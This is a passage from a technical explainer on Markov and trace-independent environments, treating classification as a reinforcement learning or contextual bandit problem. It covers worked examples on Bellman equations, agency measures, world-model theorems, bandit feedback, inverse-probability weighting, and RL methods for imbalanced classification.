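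Some of the low scores may be correct. The noise is memoryless, since $z_t$ depends on the past only through $z_{t-1}$. If a trained policy holds a pendulum almost still, the readings are nearly constant apart from this noise, so older readings add little information. Increasing α makes the noise more persistent but does not always make older readings more useful.

Mysore also trained policies under noise from the start. Reward was significantly lower at α = 0.9 than at α = 0 in 13 of the 16 pairs. It fell from 8,920 to −42 for SAC on HalfCheetah, and from 500 to 53 for PPO on CartPole. These losses can't be attributed to memory alone, because the noise at α = 0.9 has more than five times the variance of the fresh noise alone. The paper also describes α = 0 both as independent noise and as the clean baseline. If it was clean, the comparison is between noise and no noise.

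No independent group appears to have replicated either of Mysore's scores.

### Giving a policy the missing past

A smaller experiment on CartPole avoids the noise problem. Mysore set both velocities in the observation to zero, leaving only the cart's position and the pole's angle. As with the robot on its track, two observations in a row reveal the missing velocities.

| Observation | Score, trained policy | Reward, present only | Reward, with two past observations |
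|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00 | 500 | 500 |
| Velocities hidden | 0.42 | 43 | 500 |

The policy that used past observations recovered all of the lost reward in each of five runs, which is good evidence that the missing history caused the loss. It is weaker evidence that a designer needs the score to choose a policy, because the policy with history also performed perfectly when the observations were complete. A designer could have used that policy in both cases without computing the score.

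### Reading a rejection or a pass

A rejection is evidence only against the current description of the state, which sometimes needs an extra variable rather than a longer window. Suppose one machine breaks down on 10% of its runs and another on 30%, and each is memoryless. If an analyst pools their records without noting which machine each came from, past breakdowns help identify the worse machine and so improve the forecast. Once the state includes the machine's identity, past breakdowns no longer improve the forecast. The diabetes data may have the same problem, since the test treats the patients as copies of one process although they may respond differently to insulin. A rule that drifts over time can also cause a rejection, and Shi lists separate tests for that.

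Passing the test applies only to the lags tested, the data used and the policy that produced the data. If the operator of the counting machine always does maintenance after two runs, no test on the records can detect that a third run would break it. The policy also mattered in the CartPole experiment, where the score with the velocities hidden was 0.42 under a trained policy but only 0.002 under a random one.

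The forward-backward test misses some violations at any sample size. Suppose someone tosses a gold and a silver coin at every step, and a lamp lights at the next step if the present silver coin matches the previous gold one. Given the present, the previous gold coin determines whether the lamp lights next. But if that gold coin showed heads, the lamp lights when the present silver coin shows heads and stays dark when it shows tails, so the effects cancel in the average product. Mysore's ridge regressions would miss this too, because they add up the effect of each coin separately. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of their test that would catch every such case, but found it less powerful in their experiments.

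*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses simpler checks. It sorts the steps of language models' reasoning into a few hidden regimes and tests whether the regimes form a Markov chain. One check compares two-step transition frequencies with those implied by the one-step frequencies. For the two-state machine under the run-and-repair policy, the one-step frequencies imply that a working machine will be working two days later 76% of the time. A mismatch is evidence against a Markov chain, but Ye and colleagues point out that a match does not establish one.

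Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, test instead whether memory improves performance. They trained teams of agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative tasks, most of them from benchmarks meant to test decisions under partial observability. Only 43% of the tasks needed memory for high returns, although all the learned policies depended somewhat on history. This fits Hutter's result that an agent can treat histories with different futures as the same state, as long as each action has the same value after them. The results also depend on training, since memory will look useless if the agents learn to use it badly.

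## Classification as an environment that ignores the trace

In a memoryless environment, the next observation depends only on the last observation and action, but in standard supervised classification it doesn't depend even on those. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a leaf "healthy" or "diseased". The next photograph is drawn from the same distribution, whatever the last one showed and however the classifier labeled it.

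As before, the inputs are the observations ($O = X$) and the labels are the actions ($A = Y$), so a classifier $f: X \to Y$ is a deterministic memoryless policy. Cano Córdoba writes the condition on the environment as

$$T(\tau) = T(\tau') \quad \text{for all } \tau, \tau' \in (O \times A)^*$$

An environment that meets this condition is *trace-independent*. Every trace leads to the same distribution over inputs, so this one distribution, μ ("mu"), describes the whole environment. It gives the probability of each input in the data distribution, whatever the correct label. With 10 observations and 4 actions, specifying μ takes nine numbers, compared with 369 for a memoryless environment.

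The probability of a trace also becomes simpler. For a policy π that uses only the current input,

$$P(x_1a_1 \ldots x_na_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(x_i) \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(x_i)(a_i)$$

The environment's factor does not contain the actions, so the inputs have the same joint distribution under every classifier. This means we can use one test set to measure the accuracy of any classifier not fitted to it. If a classifier labels 81% of inputs correctly in the long run, its measured accuracy on 1,000 fresh inputs has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. By contrast, the share of days on which the two-state machine works depends on its operator's policy, so one operator's records don't directly show how often another operator would face a broken machine.

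### Four kinds of environment

Trace-independence implies memorylessness, because if T is the same for all traces, it is the same for traces that end with the same pair. The converse is false. The two-state machine is memoryless, but the probability that it works the next day is 0.8 after (W, run) and 0 after (B, run).

An environment is *action-independent* if any two traces with the same observations in the same order lead to the same distribution, even if their actions differ. Such an environment can still depend on past observations.

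| Environment | What can affect the next observation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | The whole trace | A machine that breaks on its third run in a row |
| Memoryless | The last observation and action | The two-state machine |
| Action-independent | Earlier observations, but no actions | Photographs drawn from a file without replacement |
| Trace-independent | Nothing in the trace | Photographs drawn afresh from the same source each time |

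An action-independent environment may or may not be memoryless, so the four kinds are not each nested inside the next. Suppose someone checks the weather each morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella. If rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, and nothing earlier matters, the weather is both memoryless and action-independent. It is not trace-independent, because a wet day and a dry day lead to different forecasts. Every trace-independent environment is both memoryless and action-independent, but the weather example shows that the converse is false.

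### Drawing from a finite dataset

Training procedures often shuffle a dataset, go through it one example at a time, and reshuffle when they reach the end. This differs from repeatedly sampling from one distribution.

Suppose a classifier labels three photographs, A, B and C, one at a time. Each comes first with probability 1/3. If A comes first, the next is B or C, each with probability 1/2. The classifier's labels never affect the order, so the environment is action-independent. But it is not trace-independent, because A's probability falls from 1/3 to 0 after A appears.

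This environment is not even memoryless, because the next photograph can differ even when the last photograph and its label are the same. If the first two photographs are A and then B, C must come next, but if they are C and then B, A must come next.

A classifier with a memory can sometimes exploit this. Suppose it is known that exactly one of the three leaves is diseased. If the first two photographs clearly show healthy leaves, the third leaf must be diseased, however blurred its photograph is. A classifier that looks at each photograph separately would have to guess about a blurred one.

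In a large file, drawing with replacement differs little at first from drawing without it. If someone draws 100 photographs from 50,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, the chance of any repeat is about 9%. When there is no repeat, the result has the same distribution as drawing without replacement. The difference is much larger over a full pass, because 50,000 draws with replacement would miss about 37% of the photographs, while a shuffled pass shows each one exactly once.

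Expected error avoids the problem because it is defined on a new pair drawn from the data distribution, not on the next item in a file. The trace-independent environment is therefore the one in which people want the classifier to perform well, even if its training data arrived differently.

### What happens to the Bellman equation

Let $r(x,a)$ be the expected reward for giving input $x$ the label $a$. Since the next input always has the distribution μ, the Bellman optimality equation becomes

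$$V^*(x) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x' \in X} \mu(x') \, V^*(x') \Big]$$

The sum contains neither $x$ nor $a$. It is a constant, $c$, which is the average value of an input. A constant doesn't affect which label is best, so it can move outside the maximum:

$$V^*(x) = \max_{a \in A} r(x,a) + \gamma c$$

The best label is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward. This is true for every discount factor, so a classifier that maximizes long-term reward should give the same labels as one that maximizes only immediate reward.

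The constant is also easy to find. Let $m$ be the average over μ of the best immediate reward. Averaging both sides of the equation gives $c = m + \gamma c$, so

$$c = \frac{m}{1 - \gamma}$$

Solving an MDP usually takes repeated rounds of value iteration or a system of linear equations, but this one takes a single average.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward $r(x,a)$ is then $P(y = a \mid x)$, the probability that $a$ is the correct label for $x$. The optimal policy gives each input its most probable label. Statisticians call this policy the *Bayes classifier*. Its accuracy is $m$, and no classifier has a lower expected error.

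More generally, any classifier $f$ earns an average reward equal to its accuracy at each step, so its expected return is

$$E[G] = \frac{1 - \text{expected error of } f}{1 - \gamma}$$

Changing γ multiplies every classifier's return by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking. Maximising expected return is the same problem as minimising expected error.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose there are two possible inputs. Input $x_1$ occurs with probability 0.7, and its correct label is 1 with probability 0.9. Input $x_2$ occurs with probability 0.3, and its correct label is 1 with probability 0.4. The Bayes classifier labels $x_1$ as 1 and $x_2$ as 0, which gives an accuracy of

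$$m = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81$$

At γ = 0.9, the constant $c$ is 0.81/0.1 = 8.1, and its discounted value is 7.29. Adding 7.29 to each label's immediate reward gives the last column below. The same method gives the other columns.

| Input | Label | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | **0.90** | **1.71** | **8.19** |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 7.39 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 7.69 |
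| $x_2$ | 0 | **0.60** | **1.41** | **7.89** |

The bold entries are the values of the inputs. As γ grows, all the entries in a column rise by the same amount, so the better label for $x_2$ leads by 0.2 in every column.

The best action for a working machine changed at γ = 5/7 because running the machine makes a breakdown more likely, whereas a label does not affect the next input.

Value iteration also shows the contrast. Starting from zero, it finds the best label for both inputs in the first round. For the machine at γ = 0.9, running a working machine has the higher estimated value in the first two rounds, and maintaining it does not have the higher value until the third.

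### Which assumption does the work

The immediately best action is optimal if the environment is action-independent and the agent's earlier actions don't affect its rewards. The expected future value then depends on the observations so far but is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares actions.

For example, carrying the umbrella doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so the person's best choice each morning is whatever is best for that day. But a wet morning can have a lower value than a dry one, partly because more wet mornings are likely to follow. Trace-independence also removes this difference in what is likely to follow. In the two-input example, $x_1$ is worth 0.3 more than $x_2$ at every discount factor, only because it is easier to label.

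The problem therefore splits into separate one-step decisions. Gazi and colleagues similarly describe contextual bandits, where inputs also arrive independently of past actions, as MDPs that last a single step.

The condition on rewards matters because a requirement can link decisions even when the inputs are independent. For example, Cano Córdoba studies classifiers that accept or reject applicants from two groups, with a *demographic parity* requirement that the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most κ at the end of a run of decisions.

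Suppose the run has five decisions and κ is 0.15. The first four applicants all come from group $a$, and the classifier accepts two of them, so group $a$'s acceptance rate is 0.5. If the fifth comes from group $b$, the classifier cannot comply, because group $b$'s rate will be 1 if it accepts this applicant and 0 if it rejects them. To be sure it could comply under this order of arrivals, the classifier would have had to accept all of the first four or reject all of them.

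The best decision now depends on how many people from each group the classifier has already accepted and rejected. If the state includes these counts, it changes with every decision and the environment is no longer trace-independent. Cano Córdoba's fairness shields keep such counts and override the classifier when necessary, at the lowest expected cost. He tested them on four standard datasets, in runs of 100 decisions for demographic parity. Every shielded run stayed within the limit, as the construction guarantees, but accuracy usually fell.

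### How much a classifier can influence

Although the model treats a classifier as an agent, the classifier can't steer its environment. A measure from research on accountability makes this precise.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted to tell after an accident whether an autonomous agent had acted towards causing it. They model the environment as an MDP and the event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, as a set of states. From a given state $s$, let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the agent's policy reaches the event. Let $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under comparison achieves. The *scope of agency*, or *agency* for short, is

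$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)$$

and the *intention quotient* is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

Agency measures how much the choice of policy can affect the event's probability. The intention quotient measures how close the agent comes to making the event as likely as possible. It is 1 for a policy that maximizes the event's probability and 0 for one that minimizes it.

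A working machine breaks down by tomorrow with probability 0.2 if the operator runs it and 0.05 if the operator maintains it, so the agency for this event is 0.15. The intention quotient is 1 for running the machine and 0 for maintaining it. If the operator tosses a coin to choose, the probability of a breakdown is 0.125 and the intention quotient is 0.5.

The original definitions set no deadline, which can change the result completely. Even with daily maintenance, a working machine eventually breaks down with probability 1, so the operator has no agency over whether it ever breaks. If the machine starts out broken, the operator's agency over whether it ever works again is 1, because repairing it every day eventually succeeds, while only trying to run it never does.

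A high intention quotient is evidence that an agent intends an event, but not proof. An agent that acts at random could have a high quotient by chance, and an agent that intends the event may have a lower one because of imperfect training or competing goals. The quotient is also weak evidence when agency is low, because the agent could hardly have changed the outcome. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion only if the agency is above a chosen threshold. When they combine the quotients along a trace, they weight each state's quotient by the agency at that state.

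In a trace-independent environment, the agency over future inputs is always zero. Let $S$ be any set of inputs, and let the event be that at least one of the next $k$ inputs belongs to $S$. Each input misses $S$ with probability $1 - \mu(S)$, independently of the others, so for every policy

$$P_\pi = 1 - \big(1 - \mu(S)\big)^k$$

The right-hand side does not contain π, so $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are equal. In the two-input example, $x_2$ occurs at least once in the next three inputs with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, whatever labels the classifier gives. Without a deadline, the probability is 1 if $\mu(S)$ is positive and 0 otherwise, again for every policy.

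The intention quotient is then 0/0, which is undefined. Agency over future inputs is zero in every scenario the environment can produce, so it doesn't help to generate similar scenarios and compute the two measures there, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues usually do when evidence is weak. A record of inputs and labels therefore gives no evidence that the classifier was trying to bring about particular inputs.

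The classifier does have agency over whether its label for the current input is correct, but over nothing else. Suppose the next state also records whether the last label was right. For $x_1$, label 1 is correct with probability 0.9 and label 0 with probability 0.1, so the agency is 0.8. For $x_2$, the agency is only 0.2, because even the better label is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes classifier has an intention quotient of 1 in both cases.

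This depends on the environment as well as the classifier. If the same function $f$ runs in an environment where its labels affect which inputs come next, it can have agency over those inputs without any change to its code.

### What a good policy reveals about its environment

Since a classifier cannot influence future inputs, it gains little from predicting them. The Bayes classifier depends on which label is most probable for each input, but not on the input distribution μ. If $x_1$ occurred with probability 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same labels would still be best, although the accuracy would fall from 0.81 to 0.63. The label assigned to each input therefore doesn't reveal which of the two distributions is the real one.

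However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of long-term goals, its policy contains an approximate copy of the environment's transition probabilities. They call this copy a *world model*.

In their theorem, the environment is a finite MDP without rewards. The agent sees the state and has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible probability, where $\delta$ is its permitted failure rate.

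The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know the probability that a working machine still works after a day of running, which is 0.8. The agent's goal is to put the machine through ten such days, returning it to working order in between when necessary, and to satisfy one of two conditions:

- its first action is "run", and the machine survives at most $k$ of the ten days
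- its first action is "maintain", and the machine survives more than $k$ of them

The first action commits the agent to one side of the bet. The probability of surviving at most 7 days is 0.32, and the probability of surviving at most 8 is 0.62, so an optimal agent bets on "more than 7" when $k$ is 7 and on "at most 8" when $k$ is 8. Its choice switches at 8 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.8.

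An imperfect agent's bets are also informative. If δ is 0.5, the agent can take the worse side of a bet only if that side is at least half as likely to win as the better one. At $k = 7$ the worse side is slightly less than half as likely to win, so the agent must still bet on "more than 7". At $k = 8$ it may choose either side, and at $k = 9$ it must bet on "at most 9". It therefore switches at 8 or 9, which gives an estimate of 0.8 or 0.9.

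For a transition with probability $P$ and goals that involve $n$ attempts, the general bound on the error is

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

For the machine, this is about 0.13 with δ = 0 and 0.18 with δ = 0.5. The bound approaches zero as $n$ grows, for any δ below 1, so even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

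Rare transitions are an exception. A transition with probability 0.01 most likely doesn't happen in ten attempts, so the agent always bets on the lower side and the estimate is 0. The agent doesn't need to know that the transition exists.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals built from ten repetitions, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. The most experienced agents' error fell to about 0.03 with longer goals. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked well on average.

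These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents trained without an explicit model end up with one. The theorem is the paper's only support for that claim.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues prove a contrasting result for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal for all these goals, its policy gives no bound on any transition probability tighter than 0 to 1.

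The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every action is then equally good for every immediate goal, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probability of each next state. No procedure given only the policy can rule out such an environment, so none can narrow down the probabilities.

A myopic policy may still show which of two actions is at least as good for a goal. If an operator who wants the machine to work tomorrow maintains it today, this suggests that the machine is at least as likely to work tomorrow if maintained as if run. But those probabilities could be 0.95 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01.

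In a trace-independent environment, all actions have the same effect on the next input. The theorem about long-term goals still applies if every input has a positive probability, so an agent with such goals can still need a model of the environment. Suppose an agent uses its first label to bet on whether $x_2$ will appear at most $k$ times in the next ten inputs or more than $k$ times. If an optimal agent switches sides at $k = 3$, we can infer that $x_2$ has a probability of about 0.3. The agent has no influence on the inputs, but it needs to know how common $x_2$ is to choose the right side.

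So the goals determine whether the agent needs a model of its inputs. A classifier whose reward depends only on the present label never faces a bet of this kind.

The theorems concern only what a policy must contain. A classifier may well learn a detailed model of its inputs during training, even though its labels don't require one. Richens and colleagues point out that finding a world model in a policy doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it doesn't cover POMDPs.

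The Bayes classifier does not depend on μ because it can choose a label for each input separately. A real classifier may be too simple to do that, and its best labels can then depend on how often each input occurs, because it has to favour the common ones. Suppose it has to give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same label. When $x_1$ has probability 0.7, label 1 is better, with an accuracy of 0.75 against 0.25 for label 0. When $x_1$ has probability 0.1, label 0 is better, with 0.55 against 0.45.

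## Labels, rewards and feedback: what the transition function leaves out

In a trace-independent environment, the distribution μ gives the probability of each input but not the correct labels. The Bayes classifier uses the probabilities $P(y \mid x)$, and a learner that doesn't know them needs some way to learn them. The model therefore has to specify where the correct label appears and what information about it the learner receives.

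### Where to put the correct label

A modeller can keep the correct label hidden and let it affect only the reward, as in the earlier example with two inputs. T then stays the same.

Alternatively, the correct label can appear one step late, as part of the next observation. The agent labels $x_t$ and then sees the pair $(x_{t+1}, y_t)$. This changes T, because the next observation now depends on the last one. In the two-input example, the label in the next observation is 1 with probability 0.9 after $x_1$ and 0.4 after $x_2$. The environment is therefore no longer trace-independent. It is still memoryless, and it is still action-independent because the correct label doesn't depend on the agent's guess.

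If the observation includes the reward instead, as in Leike's percepts, the next observation also depends on the agent's action.

| What the agent sees next | What can affect it | Kind of environment |
|---|---|---|
| The next input | Nothing in the trace | Trace-independent |
| The next input and the last correct label | The last input | Memoryless and action-independent |
| The next input and the last reward | The last input and the agent's label for it | Memoryless |

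In all three cases the inputs themselves ignore the agent. Its labels can affect only what it learns about them.

### Full feedback and bandit feedback

With *full feedback*, the learner sees the correct label after every guess, so it can work out what reward any other label would have earned. Supervised learning has full feedback, usually with all the labels available before training starts. With *bandit feedback*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, the learner sees only the reward of the label it chose. A decision problem with independent inputs and bandit feedback is a *contextual bandit*. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor, who observes the effects of only the treatments she prescribes. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats feedback as one of three dimensions of online learning problems, along with the environment's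 resistance to the learner and the complexity of its structure.

Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and the learner guesses at random. On average, one guess in ten is right, and the reward then reveals the correct label. After a wrong guess, the learner can rule out only the label it guessed, which leaves nine. Measured by entropy, the correct label provides 3.32 bits of information per round, while the reward provides 0.47.

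With two labels, the difference disappears if exactly one label is correct and the reward shows whether the agent chose it, because a wrong guess then also reveals the right answer. Other rewards are harder to interpret. Barto and Dietterich point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that an option is better only relative to the other, so the learner has to examine both. For example, a treatment that helps a patient a little may still be worse than an untried one.

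A learner may make more mistakes when feedback is weaker. Suppose we know that one of 1,000 candidate classifiers is always right, and the learner gives each input the most common label among the remaining candidates. With full feedback, it can discard every candidate that was wrong. Whenever the learner's label is wrong, at most half of the candidates remain, because those that chose the correct label cannot outnumber those that chose the learner's. It can therefore make at most 9 mistakes. With bandit feedback, a mistake rules out only the candidates that chose the same wrong label. If there are ten labels, this is at least a tenth of the remaining candidates, so the learner can make at most 65 mistakes.

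### Inverse-probability weighting

Usually no candidate is right every time, so the learner has to estimate how accurate each one is. With full feedback, it can evaluate all of them on one test set. With bandit feedback, it can evaluate a candidate only on the rounds where it chose the same label as that candidate.

Averaging the reward over only the rounds in which the learner chose label 1 can be misleading. Suppose the learner chooses label 1 for 90% of the $x_1$ inputs and 10% of the $x_2$ inputs. We want the accuracy of a classifier that always answers 1, which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. But $x_1$ makes up about 95% of those rounds, so their average reward is 0.88.

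*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability with which the learner chose that label. For a classifier $f$, a round with input $x$, label $a$ and reward $r$ contributes

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = f(x)] \cdot r}{\pi(x)(a)}$$

The numerator contains a 1 if the learner's label agrees with $f$'s and a 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the learner gives $x_2$ label 1 only a tenth as often as $f$ does, so each reward from those rounds counts ten times. The expected value of $\hat{v}$ equals the accuracy of $f$ as long as the learner gives every label $f$ would choose a positive probability.

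The drawback is a larger variance. If the learner picks uniformly among $K$ labels and $f$ has accuracy $m$, a round contributes $K$ with probability $m/K$ and 0 otherwise. The mean is correct, at $m$, but the variance is $Km - m^2$, which grows with the number of labels, compared with $m - m^2$ under full feedback. The standard errors for an accuracy of 0.81 and 1,000 rounds are as follows.

| Feedback | Standard error, percentage points |
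|---|---|
| Full | 1.2 |
| Bandit, 2 labels | 3.1 |
| Bandit, 10 labels | 8.6 |
| Bandit, 100 labels | 28 |

With ten labels, reducing the standard error to 1.2 points would take about 48,000 rounds. The method can also waste information, as the row for two labels shows. With only two labels, the reward reveals the correct one, so a learner that recorded it would have a standard error of 1.2 points.

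Choosing labels less evenly doesn't remove the problem. A learner that usually chooses one label and tries each of the others 1% of the time has to multiply the rewards for the others by 100.

### Regret

Trying out labels also costs reward. A learner's *regret* after $n$ rounds is the total reward of the best candidate classifier minus the learner's own total. With $N$ candidates and $K$ labels, the standard worst-case bounds on expected regret are, up to constants,

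$$\sqrt{n \ln N} \ \text{ with full feedback} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{K n \ln N} \ \text{ with bandit feedback}$$

For 10,000 rounds, 1,000 candidates and ten labels, these come to about 263 and 831. Both grow more slowly than $n$, so the average regret per round goes to zero, but the bandit learner needs about $K$ times as many rounds to reach the same average.

### A learner needs memory

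The Bayes classifier is memoryless, but learning it takes memory, just as learning an unknown transition function does. The label that a learning algorithm gives the 500th leaf depends on the 499 earlier leaves and the feedback on them, even though the environment does not depend on the trace. Once training is over, the designer can freeze the classifier and discard the trace.

Because of this difference, the discount factor γ can affect which label is best for an agent that is still learning from bandit feedback, although it has no effect for an agent that knows the probabilities.

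Suppose a doctor has a drug that helps 60% of patients, and a new drug that helps either every patient or none, with equal probability. Patients arrive independently of what she prescribes, and she gets a reward of 1 for each one she helps. The old drug has the higher expected reward for the next patient, 0.6 compared with 0.5. But after trying the new drug once, she knows which kind it is and can prescribe the better drug, for an expected reward of 0.8 per later patient. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected total discounted reward is 7.7 if she starts with the new drug and 6.0 if she always uses the old one. The trial is worthwhile whenever γ is above 1/3.

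If the doctor could also see what the other drug would have done, she would learn about the new drug from the first patient whichever drug she prescribed, so she should start with the old drug at any discount factor. Under bandit feedback, therefore, an action can have long-term value because of the information it provides, even if it doesn't affect the inputs.

Choosing which inputs to label is a borderline case. In *Reinforced Meta Active Learning* (Katz and Kravchik, 2022), an agent sees a classifier's prediction for each arriving input and decides whether to request the correct label and retrain the classifier. The decision affects the classifier's prediction for the next input, but not which input arrives. Katz and Kravchik argue that the prediction depends mainly on the input, so they combine a contextual bandit method with one that looks further ahead. When the agent rejects an input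 during its own training, they train a mock classifier on that input and measure the change in accuracy. The reward then reflects what labeling the input would have achieved, which ordinary bandit feedback doesn't show.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A designer who has all the correct labels can still hide them and train a classifier by trial and error. Researchers do this to test bandit algorithms, since the hidden labels show how well each algorithm could have done. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) mentions one such comparison on 300 classification datasets.

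Others have hoped to get better classifiers this way. Wiering and colleagues (2011) had agents apply a sequence of actions to each input, which changed memory cells to store information about the input. These actions do change the state, because they change the memory cells. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the results were competitive, but the amount of computation limited the method to small tasks.

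Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, instead made each input a single step. They studied datasets where one class is much rarer than the other, as when a few patients in a thousand have a disease. Their agent is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the return of each action. It labels a shuffled dataset one example at a time. The reward for a minority example is 1 if the label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. For a majority example, the reward is λ or −λ, where λ is the ratio of minority to majority examples. The discount factor is 0.1. An episode ends when the agent has labelled the whole dataset or mislabels a minority example.

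They compared this with a plain supervised network and with standard corrections for imbalance. *Cost-sensitive* training weights errors on the minority class more heavily, and *threshold adjustment* changes the classifier's cutoff after training. The scores below are the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that misclassifies every minority example scores 0.

| Dataset and class ratio | Plain | Cost-sensitive | Threshold adjustment | Deep Q-network |
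|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10% | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.678 | **0.820** |
| Film reviews, 2% | 0.034 | 0.559 | 0.355 | **0.682** |
| Animals and cars, 0.5% | 0.579 | 0.853 | **0.901** | 0.890 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.05% | 0.694 | 0.921 | 0.916 | **0.941** |

The deep Q-network had the highest score in 22 of 23 imbalanced settings. On balanced versions of the six datasets, its score was never more than 0.006 higher than the plain network's.

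### Whether the discount helped

If the agent's labels don't affect which inputs come next, a discount factor above zero should not change the best classifier. Lin and colleagues make future reward depend on the label by ending the episode when the agent misclassifies a minority-class example. Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022) use the same rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, explaining that they have to introduce a dependency artificially because the chosen label doesn't determine the next example.

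At a discount factor of 0.1, the rule has very little effect on which classifier is best. With a class ratio of 10%, a perfect classifier receives an average reward of only about 0.18 per step, and the discounted value of continuing the episode is about 0.02. The difference between a right and a wrong answer on a minority example therefore rises from 2 to 2.02. Raising the minority reward by 1% would have the same effect without any episodes.

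Lin and colleagues also argue that ending episodes early makes the stored sample of past steps, on which the network trains, less skewed towards the majority class. But each new episode starts with a fresh shuffle of the same data. Even if the network got every minority example wrong, an episode on the 10% film reviews would last 10.59 steps on average and contain one minority example. In the whole dataset, one example in 10.60 is from the minority class, so the proportions hardly change.

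The improvement over cost-sensitive training probably comes from other differences between the methods, such as their loss functions, learning rates or stopping rules, rather than from treating the task as sequential. Lin and colleagues report results for seven values of λ but only one of γ, so their experiments cannot show whether the sequential treatment helped.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically cope with imbalance either. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a contextual bandit with two contexts and two actions. The right action for a context earns 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. If one context occurs 90% of the time, an agent that always takes the best action for the common context earns 0.58 on average, almost as much as the 0.60 it would earn by choosing the right action in each context. The paper proves that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, learns to use the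 context if the two contexts are sufficiently balanced, but that imbalance biases it towards one action.

Yang and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes and tested it on medical data. In one task, the classifier screened emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. It had the best balance between the classes at three of four hospital groups, but a simpler deep Q-network without their changes to the architecture did worst at all four, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to explain the result.

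Eshuijs and colleagues object that an MDP whose steps run from one example to the next assumes a dependence between examples that doesn't exist. They use a contextual bandit instead, in which every episode ends after one label and γ drops out of the calculation. They also make a closer comparison with supervised learning, using the same classifier architecture and weights for both. The task is to identify which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, with similar accuracy for men and women. PPO is another deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The F1 score here weights rare and common professions equally.

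| Method | Accuracy, % | Gender gap | F1 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, weighted | **80.1** | **7.1** | **71.7** | **1.0** |
| PPO, weighted | 79.2 | 8.5 | 66.0 | 2.9 |
| Deep Q-network, weighted | 79.2 | 10.1 | 66.4 | 57.4 |

The accuracies are close, but both reinforcement learning algorithms failed to recognise two very rare professions. Bandit feedback may be part of the reason, because a network that never predicts a profession never receives a reward for it, whereas the supervised network receives the correct label every time.

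One of the weightings that Eshuijs and colleagues tried is also called "inverse probability weighting", but it divides by the frequency of each combination of profession and gender, not by the probability of an action. It made training unstable, and PPO's accuracy fell to 45.8%.

This comparison uses a different task and different data from the 2019 experiments, so it does not replicate them. There also appears to be no replication from 2025 or 2026. *LRA-GNN* (2025), which estimates age from photographs of faces, builds on the idea of treating classification as an MDP but doesn't test the earlier results. The case for a positive discount in ordinary classification is therefore weak.

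### Paying for features

The situation is different if the agent can gather information before it answers. Suppose 40% of leaves have a disease that is invisible in photographs. An agent that labels every leaf "healthy" is right 60% of the time. The agent can also order a laboratory test that is right for 90% of diseased leaves and 90% of healthy ones. Ordering the test gives a reward of −0.1, a correct label gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the agent gives a label.

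Buying the test changes the state from "untested" to "positive" or "negative". Testing and then labelling is worth 0.9γ − 0.1, while labelling immediately is worth 0.6. The agent should therefore buy the test only if γ is above 7/9 (about 0.78). At γ = 0 it would never buy the test, however cheap.

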